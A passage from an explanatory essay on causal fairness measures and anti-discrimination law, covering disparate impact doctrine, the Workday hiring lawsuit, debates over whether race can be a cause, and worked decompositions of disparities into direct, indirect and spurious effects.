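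None of these criteria establishes who has the authority to apply them. Kilbertus and colleagues define a resolving variable as one whose influence "we" accept. If a developer makes that judgement alone, she can approve her own model. An employer knows the job best but benefits from a lenient judgement. Legislatures and courts have a better claim to decide for everyone, but they rarely rule on individual variables in advance.

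### Disparate treatment and disparate impact in the United States

US law distinguishes *disparate treatment*, treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic, from *disparate impact*, in which a neutral practice disadvantages a group without adequate justification. Disparate treatment generally requires intent or an explicit classification. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth et al., 2024) reports that most scholars have therefore assumed a developer can avoid it by leaving the characteristic out of the model, unless she deliberately picks variables to disadvantage a group. On that assumption, most claims about unintended proxies depend on disparate impact.

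The Supreme Court recognised disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* in 1971, and Congress wrote it into employment law in 1991 (JURIST, *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC 'disparate impact' policies*, 2026). A case has traditionally had three steps (Knappenberger, *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, 2026). The claimant first shows that a specific policy caused a significant statistical disparity. The employer can then answer that the policy serves a legitimate business purpose. The claimant can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

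This procedure resembles the sceptic's stance. Once the claimant has shown a disparity, the employer has to defend the variable that produced it, and business necessity plays the role of a resolving variable. Charlotte Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, gives an example from her time as chair of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces these laws. In 2021 the EEOC won relief for women whom a trucking company had refused to hire because of a test. The company had no evidence that the test was related to the job, and many of the women had already done similar work successfully.

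The federal government has tried to reverse the presumption since April 2025, when President Trump told agencies in Executive Order 14281 to give disparate-impact enforcement a low priority. On 9 June 2026 the Justice Department announced that its Office of Legal Counsel considered the EEOC's disparate-impact guidelines unconstitutional. Knappenberger quotes the office's view that the doctrine covers only practices that "reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination". Under that view, employers would need to show only that a practice is reasonable, useful or helpful for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, SAT scores and background checks would count as job-related by default, which is close to the benevolent observer's position.

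The office argued that liability for unequal outcomes pushes employers into race-based decisions, according to CBS News' *DOJ finds EEOC violated civil rights laws*. The concern has some merit, because the easiest way to avoid a claim is to equalise the numbers. Burrows replies that the law forbids only *unjustified* impact, so an employer can keep a job-related test that has no less discriminatory alternative. The pressure on employers must then depend on how hard it is to prove a justification. In an essay summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), the law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson also reject the opinion, arguing that it misdescribes the standard of proof and misreads the statute.

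The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell advised employers that the opinion does not amend the statute or bind courts. It also leaves private and state-law claims in place, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). But the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its disparate-impact guidelines (Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*), and in October it revoked its guidance on arrest and conviction records (Law360's *EEOC Eliminates Long-Standing Criminal History Guidance*). Those records lie on the path race → policing → arrest record → hiring. Given the evidence of unequal enforcement, that path is hard to defend unless the record is closely related to the job.

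Fourteen state attorneys general issued a *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* in September 2026. They maintain that disparate-impact liability remains constitutional and enforceable, and that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite statutes. They also say that justification depends on context, such as the needs of a particular business or profession. Federal officials could therefore presume that a national employer's test is legitimate while a state attorney general demands evidence.

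### The Workday case

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading lawsuit over proxies in hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023 after companies that use Workday's screening tools rejected him more than 100 times. He argues that the software could infer his race from his attendance at a historically Black college, his age from his graduation year and his disability from personality tests, according to Fisher Phillips' *AI Workplace Screener Faces Bias Lawsuit*.

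Workday told Fortune (2025) that its tools look only at listed qualifications and are "not trained to use—or even identify—protected characteristics". Such unawareness does not rule out proxy effects. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday trains its models on employers' existing workforces, which could reproduce past prejudice in hiring. Workday disputes this.

The judge in the Workday hiring case rejected the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claim to proceed (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). The court accepted that Workday could be liable as an "agent" of the employers because they had plausibly delegated rejecting and advancing candidates to it (Akin Gump, *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed*, 2026). In May 2025, the court provisionally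 let people over 40 join the age claim as a group, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026, it let claims under California law go ahead (Law360, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*).

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its filings. Workday argues that two companies built the three disputed features, that each employer configures them, and that recruiters make the decisions. If so, the causal graph may differ between employers. The court had rejected a similar argument when it provisionally approved the age group, according to Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025), but that stage required less evidence.

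Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert declined to give an opinion on causation, and that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weaker than it looks because people join such a lawsuit after employers reject or ignore them, so their outcomes would look alike even if the software had harmed many of them. A better test would compare selection rates by group among all applicants, with and without the feature. The hearing on both motions is scheduled for 9 March 2027, and the court has not decided whether the software discriminated.

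### When a proxy makes discrimination direct in Europe

EU law distinguishes *direct discrimination*, which is less favourable treatment on grounds of a protected characteristic, from *indirect discrimination*, in which a neutral criterion puts a group at a particular disadvantage. Weerts and colleagues explain that direct discrimination does not require intent. A company can defend indirect discrimination with a proportionate justification, but can almost never justify direct discrimination. In Kilbertus and colleagues' terms, a variable that makes discrimination direct is a proxy that a company can almost never justify treating as a resolving variable.

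A proxy makes discrimination direct if it is "inextricably linked" to the protected characteristic. In *Dekker*, the EU's Court of Justice held that a decision based on pregnancy was made on grounds of sex. Correlation is a poor measure of such a link. Most women are not pregnant at any given time, so whether an applicant is pregnant usually reveals little about their sex, but a rule against pregnant applicants can exclude only women. People of every group can share a postcode or work part-time, so a rule based on either is more likely to be indirect discrimination.

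Weerts and colleagues propose two tests for an algorithm. The first, proxy capacity, requires the model to contain a criterion, or a combination of criteria, that is inextricably linked to the protected characteristic. The second, proxy use, requires the model to apply that criterion and someone to receive less favourable treatment as a result. Combinations matter because several inputs may together identify a group even when none does so alone.

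The reason a proxy predicts the outcome may matter too. Prince and Schwarcz define proxy discrimination narrowly, and Weerts and colleagues illustrate their definition with an insurer that uses membership of a patient support group to detect the gene for Huntington's disease. The gene explains both the membership and the medical costs. If education instead affects both an applicant's vocabulary and her religious belief, a hiring model that rewards vocabulary may disadvantage religious people without using vocabulary to detect religion. Prince and Schwarcz would call this indirect discrimination but not proxy discrimination.

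### Where lawyers and causal models disagree

Business necessity and the requirement that treatment be "on grounds of" a characteristic both fit the causal reading well. But "cause" refers to different arrows in law and in causal modelling. In a disparate-impact case, the claimant has to show that the employer's *practice* caused the gap, not that *race* caused anyone's rejection. Suppose one racial group is younger on average and an employer requires ten years of experience. The requirement excludes more of that group, which could support a claim. But if age is a confounder, no directed path runs from race to the decision, so even the sceptic has no path to object to.

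The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion makes causation harder to prove because claimants would have to show that the practice itself, not external factors, produced the disparity. In *Griggs*, a power company required a high-school diploma in a state with a history of segregated schooling, so one path was race → schooling → diploma → job. Either dropping the requirement or equalizing schooling would have closed that path. The requirement and the unequal schooling are therefore both causes, and a causal graph cannot show which one a court should hold responsible. If courts treated unequal schooling as an external factor, claimants like those in *Griggs*, who won unanimously in the Supreme Court, would have a much harder case.

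Intention is another point of disagreement, because the causal graph does not represent it. The same equations may describe a manager who uses postcodes to keep out Black applicants and one who uses them to find people who live nearby. US disparate-treatment law treats the two managers differently. Direct discrimination under EU law does not require intention, but the courts also recognise cases in which a protected characteristic influenced a decision-maker's thinking, perhaps unconsciously. Weerts and colleagues found no clear test in those cases that could apply to a machine.

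A legal claim can also depend on whether "using" a proxy includes its effects on other inputs. Weerts and colleagues describe a hiring model that gives programming experience a large weight and degree subject almost none. Under the definition of Kilbertus and colleagues, the model can still count as discriminating by degree subject if studying computer science leads to more experience. An employer's lawyer would probably answer that the company selected for experience, and would defend that criterion instead.

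Weerts and colleagues offer their tests as a way to find warning signs, not as proof that a model is lawful. A model that passes both tests may still be unlawful, because the Court of Justice has decided intuitively, and sometimes inconsistently, which criteria are inherently discriminatory.

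## What it means to change a person's race or sex in a model

An analyst measures the effect of race or sex along any path, legitimate or not, by changing A in a causal model and following the consequences. In the loan example, this lowered the applicant's predicted risk from 7 to 5, but it is unclear what the change describes. It must be more than a new entry for race on her form, because the prediction model ignores that entry. If she had been born into the other group, she might have had a different neighbourhood and credit file. But she would also have had different parents, so it is doubtful that she would be the same person.

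The same difficulty arises in law. In 2020 the Supreme Court said that the causal test in employment law is to "change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes" (quoted in Mossé, Schechtman and colleagues, 2025, *Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction*). The test is hard to apply if sex or race cannot change without changing much else.

### Whether race and sex can be causes

The statisticians Paul Holland and Donald Rubin have a slogan, "No causation without manipulation". In their framework, the effect of a treatment on a unit u is

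Y_t(u) − Y_c(u),

the outcome for u with the treatment minus the outcome for the same u without it. Holland argued in 1986 that an attribute such as race cannot be a treatment, because a person whose race changed would no longer be the same unit. On his view, "race caused the refusal" can report only an association.

Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, describes a related problem of timing. If race is fixed at birth, then schooling, income and manner of speech all come later. Holding them constant removes part of the effect of race, but if they vary, the analyst is no longer comparing people who differ only in race.

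The economist James Heckman replied that Holland had confused measuring an effect with defining one. Clark Glymour and Madelyn Glymour defended the causal view in a 2014 commentary, *Race and Sex Are Causes*. *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* describes the manipulation rule as a dogma in some research communities. Mossé and colleagues report the philosopher Naftali Weinberger's comparison with smoking. Researchers may not make people smoke, but they can estimate the effects of smoking by comparing similar people who do and don't. The comparison shows that a practical obstacle to manipulating something doesn't rule out treating it as a cause. But it is clear what it would mean for a particular person to take up smoking, and the dispute about race is over whether any such definite change exists.

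Kusner and colleagues treat changing a person's race or sex, written do(A = a), as shorthand for many specific interventions, each of which may be possible even if nobody could carry them all out together. For the loan applicant, these might include changing her name, her appearance and the streets where estate agents showed her parents houses. They consider it counterproductive to deny that race and sex are causes, because a claim of unfairness depends on plausible causal chains from race or sex to the outcome.

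VanderWeele and Robinson (2014), in *On the causal interpretation of race in regressions*, offer a similar reading, in which the effect of race is the joint effect of physical traits such as skin colour, the parents' physical traits, genetic background and cultural context. They acknowledge that this reading requires strong assumptions. In their weaker reading, the question is how large a health gap would remain if Black people's family and neighbourhood circumstances had the same distribution as White people's, with no change to anyone's race. In the loan model, the analyst would give applicants with A = 1 neighbourhoods drawn at random from those of the other group. The two-point gap in average risk would disappear, because race affects the score only through neighbourhood.

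Kilbertus and colleagues also avoid intervening on race, and change its proxies instead, such as a name or the language spoken at home. A prediction is free of proxy discrimination, in their sense, if

P(Ŷ | do(P = p)) = P(Ŷ | do(P = p′)) for all values p and p′.

An analyst can understand this test without imagining anyone with a different race, but the test covers only the proxies she chooses. Suppose race also affects the credit file directly, so that M = P + A + U_M, and the bank uses M − P as its score. An applicant's score would then equal A + U_M. Moving her to another neighbourhood would not change it, so the bank passes the test even though the two groups' average scores differ by one point.

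### Perceived race

James Greiner and Donald Rubin proposed studying the decision-maker instead of the person being judged. The treatment is then the race the decision-maker perceives, and it occurs when she first perceives it. Everything that happened to that person earlier can be held constant. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) call this the predominant view in causal inference, and note that its users commonly equate the effect of perceived race with disparate treatment.

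The choice of moment affects which variables an analyst should control for. Kohler-Hausmann describes a lawsuit in which the US Justice Department accused the sheriff of Alamance County, North Carolina, of discriminating against Latino drivers. The department's expert used 20,059 traffic-stop forms to estimate how being Latino affected whether a stop ended in a warning, a citation or an arrest. The judge, who ruled against the department in 2015, objected that the analysis left out factors such as how drivers reacted to the police. But an officer who treats Latino drivers worse may provoke a worse reaction, so controlling for the reaction could hide the discrimination.

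Greiner and Rubin acknowledge that their approach depends on being willing to excuse the decision-maker from responsibility for earlier events. If a bank refused an applicant because of a credit file shaped by segregation, perceived race would have no effect on the decision under their approach.

The approach fits human decision-makers better than it fits prediction models. In the earlier hiring example, reviewers gave men 6 points and women 4, so changing the gender they perceived would change a score by 2 points. The same change would have no effect on the model trained on those scores, because its only input is the applicant's degree. Yet the model scores women 0.72 points lower on average. Only a model whose inputs include names or similar signals, such as a language model that screens whole applications, could respond to the change.

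### Résumé experiments

In the best-known experiment on perceived race, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned White-sounding or Black-sounding names. Mossé and colleagues report that résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks, and that a better résumé raised callbacks more for White-sounding names than for Black-sounding ones.

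Because the names were assigned at random, the quality of the résumés cannot explain the difference. The experiment identifies the effect of the name on callbacks for the résumés the researchers sent. It leaves out any effect of race on what real applicants can put on a résumé. The hypothetical callback rates below match both findings. In this example, half of the résumés in the experiment are strong, while 70 percent of White and 40 percent of Black real applicants have strong ones.

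| | Strong résumé | Weak résumé | Experiment | Real applicants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White names | 12% | 6% | 9% | 10.2% |
| Black names | 7% | 5% | 6% | 5.8% |

The gap is 3 points in the experiment but 4.4 points among real applicants. Unequal schooling could explain why the résumés differ, and the experiment would not detect that effect.

Even in the experiment, employers may infer different things from identical words. Kohler-Hausmann gives the example of an employer who knows that many Black neighbourhoods have worse schools, and who may therefore value a high-school diploma less on a Black applicant's résumé. The researcher could name a well-known and mostly White school on both résumés, but the employer might draw other conclusions from that. Heckman pointed out that when experiments send real people to interviews, the testers may also differ in ways that employers notice and researchers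 do not.

### The constructivist objection

According to *social constructivism*, social practices such as slavery, segregation and immigration law, not biology, created racial categories and gave them their meaning. Kohler-Hausmann argues that anyone who accepts this should stop defining discrimination as the effect of race. She says most academics do accept it, so she thinks their methods contradict their own view of race.

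*What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) applies the argument to causal graphs. It distinguishes causing something from *constituting* it, which means being part of what makes it the thing it is. Two hydrogen atoms and an oxygen atom make up a water molecule, but they do not cause it in the way that a thrown rock causes a window to break. A cause comes before its effect, while a thing and its constituents exist together.

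An analyst might model the religious category "Catholic" as a cause of attending Sunday Mass and of believing that the Pope is infallible. Causal models assume *modularity*, which means that one mechanism can be changed without changing the others. She could then replace Sunday Mass with Saturday synagogue services for all Catholics, and "Catholic" would keep its meaning and its other effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann find this absurd. A single Catholic can skip Mass and remain a Catholic, but if every Catholic switched to the synagogue, the category would have changed.

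They make the same argument about sex in the Berkeley admissions data. In a society that steers women away from mathematics, being treated as unsuited to it is part of what it means to be a woman. If so, the arrow from sex to choice of department is a mistake, because that choice is partly what defines the category. An analyst then cannot separate out "sex on its own" and isolate its direct effect on admission.

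The objection is also moral. An admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them is acting irrationally and perhaps wrongly, but this differs from rejecting women because earlobes have no social significance. If society steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics, rejecting them would start to look like discrimination. On this view, the so-called indirect effects of sex explain why basing decisions on sex is wrong, so an analyst who removes them to isolate a direct effect also removes what made the act discriminatory.

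Kohler-Hausmann therefore calls discrimination a *thick ethical concept*, one that both describes and judges an act. Suppose a man and a woman with identical résumés apply for a job wearing identical skirts, and only the woman gets an offer. Whether the employer discriminated against the man depends on what skirts mean for each sex and what an employer may fairly expect. Matching the applicants can't settle either question. Kohler-Hausmann accepts that résumé experiments can provide evidence of discrimination, but she thinks they do so because most people agree that applicants with those credentials deserve equal treatment, not because the experiments isolate race.

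The earlobe argument gives a good reason for the law to protect race and sex and not earlobes, but less reason to stop measuring direct effects. Once the law protects race, a court may still want to know whether an employer responds to a Black-sounding name. The constructivist account also does not yet offer a replacement measure. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann propose diagrams of what constitutes a category, but Kohler-Hausmann leaves open how to define each category and which treatment of it is unfair.

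### Replies to the constructivists

What it means to change a person's race in a model depends on how many features make up race. Mossé and colleagues distinguish a "thin" constructivism, on which a person's race is based on appearance and ancestry, from a "thick" one that also includes social facts such as housing and employment. On the thin view, neighbourhood is separate from race, so the loan model can include an arrow from race to neighbourhood. The thick view seems to imply that someone could change race by moving house or attending a historically Black university. Its defenders answer that race has many constituents, so changing one or two of them usually doesn't change a person's race.

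Mossé and colleagues defend using causal models even on the thick view. They compare race to a colour with many shades. A bird trained to peck at red objects will peck at a crimson one. "Red" and "crimson" cannot be separate variables in one causal graph, because nobody can change an object from red to blue while keeping it crimson. But they can appear in separate graphs, linked by a rule that translates shades into colours. The colour graph is a good summary if changing the shade and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then changing the colour. Likewise, race can appear in one graph while names, schools and neighbourhoods appear in a more detailed one.

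This answers the complaint about modularity, provided that different ways of changing race have about the same effect. The bird example meets that condition, because every change from a red shade to a blue one stops the bird pecking. The callback table doesn't meet it. A Black applicant with a weak résumé has a callback rate of 5 percent, and changing only her name raises it to 6 percent. If schooling is part of race, and changing it as well gives her a strong résumé, the rate rises to 12 percent. The effect of race would then be 1 percentage point or 7, depending on which features the analyst counts as part of race. Mossé and colleagues accept that such choices involve moral judgement, and see it as an advantage that their framework makes the choices explicit.

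A defender of causal models can also distinguish changing one person from changing a whole society. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann allow that one Catholic can skip Mass without changing what Catholicism is. By the same reasoning, we can ask how a bank would have treated one applicant had their race been different, without changing the social meaning of race. Their objection is stronger against VanderWeele and Robinson's weaker reading, which gives a whole population new circumstances. Kohler-Hausmann questions the assumption that race would still affect health in the same way in such a different world.

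### Backtracking counterfactuals

Another response is to replace the intervention with a *backtracking counterfactual*. An intervention sets a variable to a new value and leaves the past as it was, whereas in a backtracking counterfactual we ask what earlier circumstances would have gone with the new value. Kohler-Hausmann illustrates the difference by asking how Washington's metro ridership would have changed if Hillary Clinton had been inaugurated in January 2017. For her to take office, earlier events, perhaps including voter turnout, would also have had to be different. Kohler-Hausmann thinks a change of race is similar because it would require changes to the person's past.

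To compute a backtracking counterfactual, the analyst leaves all the equations unchanged and alters the background factors U. She must specify which alternative backgrounds count as close to the real one. If she sets the loan applicant's A to 0 and keeps U_P and U_M at their actual values, the predicted risk is 5, as it was under an intervention. If the applicant would have had a richer family as a member of the other group, and family wealth is part of U_M, then the applicant's credit file improves further and the predicted risk is below 5.

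Bynum, Loftus and Stoyanovich (2024), in *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse*, keep the protected attribute fixed and ask what would explain a different outcome. Substituting the loan equations gives

Ŷ = 2A + 2U_P + U_M.

With A = 1, the applicant's background terms, 2U_P + U_M, add up to 5, and her risk is 7. To have a risk of 5, she would need them to add up to 3. A person with A = 0 and the applicant's original background would have a risk of 5. The two-point disadvantage can therefore be described without changing anyone's race: people with A = 1 need background terms that add up to two points less to get the same risk.

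In an example from Bynum and colleagues, an employer hires everyone in the majority group but only those minority applicants whose qualifications exceed a threshold. If qualifications are normally distributed in both groups and the threshold is the mean, the hired minority applicants average 0.8 standard deviations above the mean, while the hired majority applicants average the mean itself. This gap reflects that minority applicants had fewer ways to get the job. Bynum and colleagues recognise that the comparison is fair only if the qualifications measure what matters for the job and not unequal access to resources.

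The method does not require modularity, so one constructivist objection does not apply to it. But the loan version still contains the equation P = A + U_P, and someone who regards neighbourhood as part of race would object to that equation too. The analyst must also decide which circumstances a person could have changed, and this cannot be determined from the data.

### Which measures survive

| Measure | What changes | Under Holland's rule | Under the constructivist objection |
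|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Nothing | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| Effect of a name or other signal | What the decision-maker sees | Allowed | Evidence of discrimination, but not an isolated effect of race |
| Effect of a proxy | The proxy, such as neighbourhood | Allowed | Doubtful if the proxy partly constitutes race |
| Gap left after equalising circumstances | Neighbourhood or income | Allowed | Doubtful, because race might come to mean something else |
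| Effects of do(A = a) | Race or sex | Rejected | Rejected if features on the path partly constitute the category |
| Backtracking measures with A fixed | Background factors | Allowed | Better placed, but the arrows out of A remain disputed |

The fifth row includes path-specific effects because they too begin by switching race and following the consequences through the graph (Phenomenal World, 2019). It also includes counterfactual fairness, which requires a person's prediction to have the same distribution as it would if her attribute had been different. Anyone who uses these measures needs an interpretation of do(A = a) like that of Kusner and colleagues, and should say which specific changes it stands for.

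Someone who accepts Holland's rule can still recover some of the same numbers. In the hiring example, the path-specific effect of gender through the degree was 0.72 points. The employer can run the model on the same application with each degree and find that a maths degree adds 1.2 points. Eighty percent of the men and 20 percent of the women have maths degrees, a difference of 0.6, and 1.2 × 0.6 = 0.72. Because this calculation changes only the degree, it cannot show whether gender caused the difference in degrees. It also gives only a group average. To claim that the loan applicant's own race raised her risk from 5 to 7, the analyst still needs a counterfactual about her.

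## Measuring how much disparity each path carries

Once an analyst has decided what do(A = a) stands for, she can try to measure how much each causal path contributes to a gap between two groups. In principle, this requires a causal graph of every variable in her data, which few people could draw with confidence. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template called the *standard fairness model*, which only requires her to sort the variables into a binary protected attribute A, confounders Z, mediators M and the outcome Y.

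The template contains the arrows A → M, A → Y, Z → M, Z → Y and M → Y. A and Z may also be associated, for historical reasons that the model does not explain. The missing arrows represent the strong assumptions that A has no effect on Z and that, apart from whatever links A and Z, no unmeasured variable affects more than one of the four groups. The analyst does not have to specify how the mediators affect one another, or how the confounders do, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these details do not change the three effects defined below.

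### The three effects

Let Y₀ and Y₁ be the outcomes a person would have under do(A = 0) and do(A = 1), and let M₀ and M₁ be the corresponding mediators. A *nested counterfactual* combines the two settings. For example, Y₁,M₀ is the outcome a person would have if A were 1 but her mediators had the values they would have under A = 0. In the loan example, her employer would treat her as a member of group 1, but her credit file would be the one she would have had in group 0.

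The direct, indirect and spurious effects are

DE = E[Y₁,M₀ | A = 0] − E[Y₀ | A = 0]

IE = E[Y₁,M₀ | A = 0] − E[Y₁ | A = 0]

SE = E[Y₁ | A = 0] − E[Y₁ | A = 1].

The direct effect is the change in Y when A goes from 0 to 1 along the arrow A → Y and the mediators stay at M₀. The indirect effect is the change in Y when A stays at 1 along that arrow and the mediators go from M₁ back to M₀. The spurious effect is the difference in Y that remains between the groups when A is set to 1 for everyone, which comes from the confounders.

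The proof that these effects account for the whole gap takes three lines:

DE − IE = E[Y₁ | A = 0] − E[Y₀ | A = 0]

DE − IE − SE = E[Y₁ | A = 1] − E[Y₀ | A = 0]

DE − IE − SE = E[Y | A = 1] − E[Y | A = 0] = TV(Y).

The last line follows because a person whose A is 1 has Y = Y₁, and likewise for 0. IE and SE have minus signs because they are defined as changes from 1 to 0, while the total variation runs from 0 to 1. The gap is therefore the sum of DE, −IE and −SE.

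### A worked example

Let Y be default on a loan, M a record of missed payments and Z being under 30, each equal to 1 if true. Thirty percent of group 0 and 50 percent of group 1 are under 30. The other probabilities are

P(M = 1) = 0.2 + 0.3A + 0.2Z

P(Y = 1) = 0.1 + 0.1A + 0.4M + 0.1Z.

In group 0, 26 percent of people have missed payments, so the default rate is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.26 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.234. In group 1, 60 percent have missed payments and the default rate is 0.490, so the gap is 0.256. The table starts from group 0 and switches one part at a time to its group 1 value.

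| Direct arrow | Missed payments | Ages | Default rate | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.234 | |
| Group 1 | Group 0 | Group 0 | 0.334 | 0.100 (direct) |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 0 | 0.454 | 0.120 (indirect) |
| Group 1 | Group 1 | Group 1 | 0.490 | 0.036 (spurious) |

In the definitions above, DE is therefore 0.100, IE is −0.120 and SE is −0.036.

The result depends on how the analyst classified the variables. If Z stood for living in a poor neighbourhood instead of being young, the analyst might well treat it as a mediator. The same data would then give an indirect contribution of 0.156 and a spurious contribution of zero.

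### What the three numbers can hide

The order of the switches did not matter in this example because each variable adds a fixed amount to the risk. Suppose instead that missed payments raise the risk of default by a further 10 points in group 1, perhaps because lenders give its members less time to catch up. Switching the direct arrow first gives a direct contribution of 0.126 and an indirect one of 0.150, while switching the mediator first gives 0.156 and 0.120. Two analysts with the same data and graph could therefore disagree about which path carries more of the disparity. Plečko and Bareinboim recommend averaging the two orders, which gives 0.141 and 0.135. This is a reasonable convention, but the extra risk comes from race and missed payments together, and no fact determines how to divide it between the two paths.

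An average effect of zero can also hide discrimination in opposite directions. In one of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples, a company favours men over women by 20 points among younger applicants and women over men by 20 points among older ones. Half of all applicants are young, so the direct effect averaged over everyone is zero. Female applicants are more often young, so the average over them is about 3.5 points in favour of men. Only separate estimates for each age group show the full 20 points.

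Effects along different paths can cancel too. Another company uses a test to hire accountants. Women do better than men of the same age, but the female applicants are younger, and younger people do worse. The two differences offset exactly, so the company hires men and women at the same rate. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that this might be acceptable if women leave accountancy early because they prefer other careers, but not if something drives them out.

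### Estimating the effects from data

The analyst can read E[Y | A = 0] and E[Y | A = 1] straight from her data. The other two averages in the table, E[Y₁,M₀ | A = 0] and E[Y₁ | A = 0], describe people nobody has observed, and estimating them requires two independence assumptions:

Y_a is independent of A, given Z

Y_a,m is independent of A and M_a′, given Z.

Here Y_a,m is the outcome with A set to a and M set to m, and a′ may differ from a. The first assumption is that, among applicants of the same age, race is independent of potential default risk. The second is that, among the same applicants, the credit file a person would have had as a member of the other group is also independent of that risk. The second assumption would be false if, say, a careless attitude to money caused both missed payments and defaults. The standard fairness model rules out such hidden common causes, so both assumptions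 follow from it. The second is especially hard to check because it relates an outcome under one value of A to a mediator under another, and no experiment can give the same person both values at once.

With these assumptions, the nested average becomes

E[Y₁,M₀ | A = 0] = Σ_z,m E[Y | A = 1, z, m] P(m | A = 0, z) P(z | A = 0).

The analyst takes group 1's default rate for each combination of age and credit file, then weights it by how common that combination is in group 0. The remaining average needs only the confounders:

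E[Y₁ | A = 0] = Σ_z E[Y | A = 1, z] P(z | A = 0).

In the example, group 1's default rate is 0.40 among older people and 0.58 among those under 30, so this comes to 0.7 × 0.40 + 0.3 × 0.58 = 0.454, as in the table.

Real data have too many combinations of variables to count people in each one, so analysts use models to estimate the averages. Plečko and Bareinboim's software combines a model that predicts the outcome with models that predict group membership. For averages such as E[Y₁], the estimate converges to the true value if either kind of model is correct. The software also predicts for each person using models trained on other people, which limits the error from overfitting.

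The data must contain members of group 1 whose mediator values are common in group 0. If almost everyone with a certain kind of credit file belongs to group 0, the few members of group 1 who have such a file receive very large weights, and the estimate of the direct effect becomes unstable. The direct effect is therefore hard to separate from the indirect one when the mediators are good proxies for group membership.

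### Paths that no amount of data can separate

Some quantities cannot be determined from the data, however large the sample. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, call a quantity *unidentifiable* if two models can share the same graph and produce the same data, yet give it different values. Chen Avin, Ilya Shpitser and Judea Pearl showed that some path-specific effects are unidentifiable even without hidden confounding.

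Take a graph in which race affects neighbourhood, and neighbourhood affects default in two ways:

- A → P → Y
- A → P → M → Y

Suppose a court accepts the path through the credit file, M, and wants to know the effect along A → P → Y alone, where P is the person's neighbourhood. The analyst must set P to its value under A = 1 on the direct path to Y, but to its value under A = 0 on the path through M. Avin, Shpitser and Pearl call a variable in this position a *recanting witness*, after a witness who changes her story. The effect depends on what share of people would live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood under one value of A but not the other, which nobody can observe because each person is seen under only one value.

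Suppose that 90 percent of people in disadvantaged neighbourhoods (P = 1) have payment trouble, compared with 10 percent elsewhere, and that people default if they have payment trouble and live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood. Two models differ only in who lives where.

| | Model I | Model II |
|---|---|---|
| P = 1 under either value of A | 40% | 0% |
| P = 1 only if A = 1 | 20% | 60% |
| P = 1 only if A = 0 | 0% | 40% |
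| P = 0 under either value of A | 40% | 0% |
| Default rate with A = 0 | 36% | 36% |
| Default rate with A = 1 | 54% | 54% |
| Default rate with A = 1 along A → P → Y only | 38% | 6% |

The last figure is 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.38 in Model I. In Model II it is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, because everyone who would live in a disadvantaged neighbourhood under A = 1 keeps a credit file from a better one. The effect along A → P → Y is therefore an increase of 2 percentage points in Model I and a decrease of 30 in Model II. Yet both models place 40 percent of group 0 and 60 percent of group 1 in disadvantaged neighbourhoods, all their observable data match, and even an experiment that assigned A at random could not distinguish them.

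The analyst could choose Model I by assuming that belonging to group 1 never moves anyone to a better neighbourhood. That seems plausible for segregated housing, but it is an extra assumption about individuals. Otherwise she can measure the two paths together, which gives 18 points in both models. The standard fairness model also avoids the problem this way, by treating all mediators as one block.

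### Reoffending in Florida and earnings in the US census

The earlier decomposition of the COMPAS data from Broward County gave only point estimates. The table adds the 95 percent confidence intervals, in percentage points, from *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*. The confounders are again age and gender, and the mediators are past offences and the current charge.

| Path | Recorded reoffending | Northpointe's predictions |
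|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 (−2.7 to 2.5) | 6.0 (3.0 to 9.0) |
| Indirect | 5.1 (3.8 to 6.3) | 7.7 (6.2 to 9.3) |
| Spurious | 3.2 (1.6 to 4.7) | 3.8 (2.2 to 5.3) |

The data are consistent with no direct effect of race on recorded reoffending, but also with an effect of 2 points in either direction. The interval for the direct effect on the predictions excludes zero, and Plečko and Bareinboim conclude that Northpointe violated the doctrine of disparate treatment.

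That conclusion goes too far, because "direct" here means only that the effect bypasses the measured mediators. According to ProPublica's 2016 investigation, the COMPAS questionnaire includes no question about race but does include questions such as whether a parent has been to prison. If race affects the answers and the answers affect the score, that influence appears here as a direct effect, although a lawyer would more naturally call it disparate impact. The intervals also reflect only sampling error. They don't account for the possibility that the causal graph is wrong or that unequal policing has distorted the records of past and new offences.

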